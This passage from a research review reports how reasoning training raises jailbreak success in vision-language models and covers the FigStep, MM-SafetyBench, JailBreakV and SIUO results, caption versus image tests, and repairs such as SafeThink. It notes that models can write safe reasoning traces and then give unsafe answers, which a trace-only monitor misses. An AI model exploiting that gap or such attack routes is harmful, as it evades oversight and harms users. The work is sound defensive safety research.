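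Results varied widely around the average, even among models with the same starting point. In the three of the seven models built from Llama 3.2 Vision, attack success on FigStep rose by 3.6 points (LlamaV-o1), 11.6 points (Mulberry-Llama) and 29.0 points (LLaVA-CoT). In MM-Eureka, built on InternVL2.5-8B, attack success changed by less than a point on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench and fell by 3.2 points on JailBreakV. The loss of safety is therefore avoidable and depends heavily on how developers teach a model to reason.

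Long reasoning sometimes helped a model notice an accidental risk. Kimi-VL-Thinking scored 35.9% for safety on SIUO, a benchmark whose texts and images are risky only in combination, up from 25.0% for the original model. But it was the only model with a clear gain. Mulberry-Llama rose by 0.6 points, MM-Eureka stayed the same, and the other four got worse. Reasoning also made Kimi-VL-Thinking more vulnerable than its original to deliberate attacks on all three jailbreak benchmarks.

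### Losses with pictures and with captions

Lou and colleagues also reran some of the tests with the pictures replaced by captions from a larger model. They did this to compare modalities, but the results also show whether reasoning training damages text and image safety equally. The table gives attack success rates before and after reasoning training.

| Original and reasoning model | MM-SafetyBench, pictures | MM-SafetyBench, captions | JailBreakV, pictures | JailBreakV, captions |
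|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, R1-Onevision | 66.5% → 79.6% | 48.2% → 65.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 6.8% → 23.2% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, LLaVA-CoT | 38.5% → 72.3% | 58.5% → 60.1% | 5.7% → 33.6% | 44.3% → 40.4% |
| Kimi-VL, Kimi-VL-Thinking | 47.7% → 61.5% | 57.6% → 55.7% | 22.5% → 33.9% | 19.3% → 29.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, MM-Eureka | 59.6% → 60.1% | 48.6% → 50.2% | 15.0% → 11.8% | 9.6% → 10.7% |

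R1-Onevision lost about as much safety with captions as with pictures, as we would expect if training had weakened a stage that both use. LLaVA-CoT became far less safe with pictures but hardly changed with captions. Its base model, Llama 3.2 Vision, seems to have had some protection that depended on the picture, which the reasoning training removed. This protection might be a separate refusal mechanism, or it might be an offset that pushes every prompt with an image towards refusal. Testing with a blank image would help distinguish them, because an offset should protect the model even when the picture shows nothing.

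The caption results for Llama call for some caution. In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern for the same model, which refused images less often than text. A caption can also state a harm that a picture only implies, or leave out text printed on the picture. These problems affect the comparison between modalities more than the comparison before and after training, since both versions of a model received the same inputs. The JailBreakV test has only 280 prompts, so small changes in its results mean little.

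### Repairing the reasoning of models that see

Lou and colleagues then tried a repair that used reasoning from a text-only model. They converted the pictures in image safety datasets to captions and had DeepSeek-R1 reason about each request under written safety guidelines. After filtering, they trained R1-Onevision and LLaVA-CoT on the original pictures with the reasoning traces and answers.

Training R1-Onevision on safety reasoning written by a model that never saw the pictures cut attack success from 72.2% to 15.8% on FigStep and from 79.6% to 21.8% on MM-SafetyBench. It also raised the SIUO safety score from 17.3% to 71.3%. Such reasoning can therefore help a model that does see pictures. But most of the improvement on the two attack benchmarks didn't require the reasoning traces. Training on the answers alone lowered attack success to 20.8% on FigStep and 16.4% on MM-SafetyBench, though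 the model then often gave short refusals and stopped writing traces.

After the repair, almost all of R1-Onevision's remaining FigStep failures followed a safe trace. The trace was safe and the answer unsafe in 15.6% of cases, while both were unsafe in only 0.2%. For LLaVA-CoT, the figures were 11.8% and 0.4%. A developer who monitors only the trace would miss the unsafe answers that follow safe traces. The training had fixed the reasoning better than the step from reasoning to answer, which is where Yin and colleagues found the refusal score falling.

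It may be enough to change the start of the trace. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, used words instead of a vector to steer six vision-language reasoning models. Their method, SafeThink, works as follows:

1. The reasoning model writes a step of its trace.
2. A separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, scores the trace so far.
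3. If the score is too low, SafeThink discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely", and samples new versions of the step.

Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough. An attack counted as a failure only if all three responses to a prompt were safe in both the trace and the answer. On average, attack success fell from 44.0% to 5.3%, while accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, stayed at 63.5%. R1-Onevision's attack success rate on HADES fell from 69.1% to 5.7%, compared with 19.1% for the model it came from. Responses took only slightly longer.

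The phrase mattered as well as the classifier. Without it, sampling up to 20 versions of a step and keeping the safest still didn't bring the score above the threshold. "Wait, think again" didn't work either. Ghosal and colleagues infer that reasoning training leaves safe behaviour in the model but makes it very unlikely under attack, and that a small cue can bring it back. This fits the evidence from text that distilled models often settle on an outcome in their first sentence. The result also suggests that text can restore refusal when the attack comes through an image.

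But SafeThink relies on Llama Guard to trigger its intervention, so it doesn't repair the reasoning model's own recognition of harm. If the classifier misses a hazard that only the picture reveals, SafeThink won't add the phrase. The MathVista result is also weak evidence about over-refusal, since few mathematics problems would trigger the classifier. Harmless questions about weapons, drugs or injuries would be a harder test. Ghosal and colleagues chose the phrase using 500 examples from the same four benchmarks, so it may work less well against unfamiliar attacks.

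### Should developers fix safety once or separately?

One repair might work everywhere because most failures seem to happen when a weak signal reaches a refusal stage that still works. Unlearning in text greatly reduced harmful answers to image attacks. A few hundred artificial tokens got a frozen model to refuse kinds of harmful picture that were not in training. Three words had much the same effect on models that reasoning training had made unsafe, and Yong and Bach needed only 50 text examples to repair such models. Changes this small probably don't build a new safety mechanism each time. Developers also have the most varied examples of harm in text, so it makes sense to start there and save scarce harmful images for what text training misses.

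The case for treating each modality and kind of training separately is that a developer can't know in advance what text training will miss. After CARE's text correction, more than a quarter of the MM-SafetyBench attacks still worked on Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA-CoT would have passed a before-and-after comparison that used captions, even though attack success with pictures had nearly doubled on one benchmark and risen sixfold on the other. The same safety data can also help one reasoning model and harm another, as STAR-1 did with Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS. Vulnerability also varied widely among the older commercial models that Lou and colleagues tested. JailBreakV attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking and 50.4% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

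The first case is mainly about where to train, and the second is strongest on where to test. Developers can reasonably share a repair between settings, but they can't assume that its results will carry over. For a vision-language reasoning model, a minimal test would run the same requests as text and as pictures, before and after reasoning training, with harmless versions of each, giving eight sets of results. Lou and colleagues' caption test supplies the four sets for harmful requests, which were enough to distinguish the damage in R1-Onevision from that in LLaVA-CoT.
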